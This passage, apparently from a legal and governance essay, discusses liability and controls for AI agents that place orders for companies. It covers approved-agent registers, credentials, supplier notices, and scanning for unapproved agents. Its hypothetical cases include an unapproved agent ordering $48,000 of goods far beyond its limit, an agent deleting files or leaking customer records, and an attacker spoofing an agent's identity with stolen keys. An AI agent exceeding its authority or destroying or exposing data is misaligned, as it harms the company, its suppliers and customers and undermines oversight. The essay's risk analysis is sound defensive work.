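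These controls also have to apply to the coordinator's own login, because an unapproved agent uses it. If she can export the whole customer list, so can the agent, however strict the limits on approved agents are. Other routes need their own controls, such as the meeting lobby that Ontario's privacy commissioner recommended to the hospital.

Controls on an agent's actions, such as a rule against deleting files, depend on enforcement more than a spending limit does. If a supplier has seen a $5,000 limit and ships $48,000 of goods anyway, its claim against the organization is weak, whether or not its software checked the order against the limit. But if the system lets an agent delete a file, showing that the agent broke a rule does not restore the file.

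### Offer an approved agent and keep a register

Some employees will use a forbidden tool if it saves them enough time, as Reeves did with ChatGPT at Butler Snow, but they have less reason to if an approved AI agent does the same work. Baker Botts suggests that organizations deploy an agent as rigorously as they would hire an employee with signing authority. The firm's recommended controls include documented limits, short-lived tokens, a way to shut the agent down, and a clear internal owner.

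A company can keep a register that lists each agent's owner, the systems it can reach, its spending limit, the date its credential expires, and the suppliers that know about it. When the owner leaves or changes jobs, the company can use the entry to cut off the agent's access the same day.

Approving an agent creates legal risks. An approved agent acts with the company's permission within its limits, so if it buys $4,800 of the wrong toner, the company probably has to pay. Approval may also weaken the company's defense when an employee uses a different agent, as with the messenger's second bicycle. Most companies should accept both risks, because a wrong order of $4,800 is cheaper than a lawsuit over $48,000, and the defense that a tool was forbidden was already modest.

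### Orders without a credential

The coordinator's AI agent had no credential, since nobody had approved it. That would have warned only a supplier that expected one.

The company can create that expectation by telling its regular suppliers that, from a certain date, it will honor only orders with a credential or a purchase order number. The notice should cover every order, including those that people write. If it covered only orders from AI agents, the supplier could say it thought the coordinator had written the disputed order herself.

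The company also has to follow its own rule. If it pays for three orders that lack a number because it needed the goods urgently, the supplier can treat those payments as a sign that the rule no longer matters. An agreed procedure under UETA has a similar weakness. The company can rely on the procedure only if it followed the procedure too, and an order from an employee's unapproved agent arguably doesn't comply.

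If a supplier never received the notice, the ordinary test for apparent authority still applies. Few suppliers now expect a credential with an emailed order, so its absence proves little. The judge in the railcar case thought CSX should have asked for a purchase order form. If credentials become as routine as those forms, a court may ask why a supplier shipped $48,000 of goods to a new customer without checking for a credential.

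### When the credential is wrong

South and colleagues expect verifiable credentials to reduce the need to rely on apparent authority. Credentials should do this as long as they match the authority the company actually gave. If they don't match, the supplier has a stronger argument for apparent authority than it would with only an email, because a credential from the company's own system is a statement by the company.

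If a clerk enters the agent's spending limit as $50,000 instead of $5,000, a $48,000 order passes every check. The company would very probably have to pay, because the supplier took proper care. The same is true if the language model mistranslates the limit and the reviewer misses the error. A credential that names the company but leaves the limit blank may be worse than no credential, since a supplier could assume there is no limit.

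South and colleagues discuss "instance spoofing", in which an attacker uses a genuine agent's identity for his own software. If he has also stolen the agent's keys, the supplier may be unable to tell the difference. The company would argue that it never authorized the attacker, but the supplier could argue estoppel if the company had left the keys exposed, or had known of the theft and been slow to revoke the credential. Short-lived credentials reduce the danger, because a thief who steals a 30-day credential on its second day can use it for four weeks, while a one-day credential expires by the next morning. The supply contract should also specify how often the supplier must check for revocations, or the two sides will argue about an order that arrived an hour after a revocation.

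### Finding unapproved agents and leaving them running

A company that compiles a register will probably find AI agents it never approved. Suppose a scan finds 40 of them, including the coordinator's, and the IT department schedules a decision for six weeks later, but her agent orders the $48,000 of stock in the third week.

The scan does not count as ratifying the order, because nobody with the power to approve the order knew about it. Nor does the scan give the agent apparent authority, unless the supplier had learned that the company was tolerating the software. But if the coordinator knew that her manager had seen the agent placing orders and had not objected, she could argue that she had implied authority to keep using it. That authority would not cover an order nearly ten times her limit, but it might cover smaller ones.

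The delay does more damage to the company's defense against other claims. If the agent deletes the supplier's file or leaks customer records in the third week, the company already knew about the agent and could have cut off its access. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal duties should follow once an organization lets an AI agent act without prior human review. Before the scan, the company could answer that it had not let this agent do anything, but that answer is much less convincing afterwards.

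The company should still scan for unapproved agents. Ignorance would not protect it from vicarious liability or from a fine under EU data-protection law, and agents that nobody looks for keep their access. Before the scan, the company should decide what it will do with the results. It could immediately suspend each agent's permission to send, delete and export, then give the owner five working days to apply for approval. It should save the logs before removing any software, because they may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

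Shutting down all the agents at once could itself cause harm, for example if customers depend on delivery notices that one of them sends. Punishing the owners could also backfire, because an employee who expects a reprimand for reporting her agent may move it to her personal laptop, where the company's scan won't find it.
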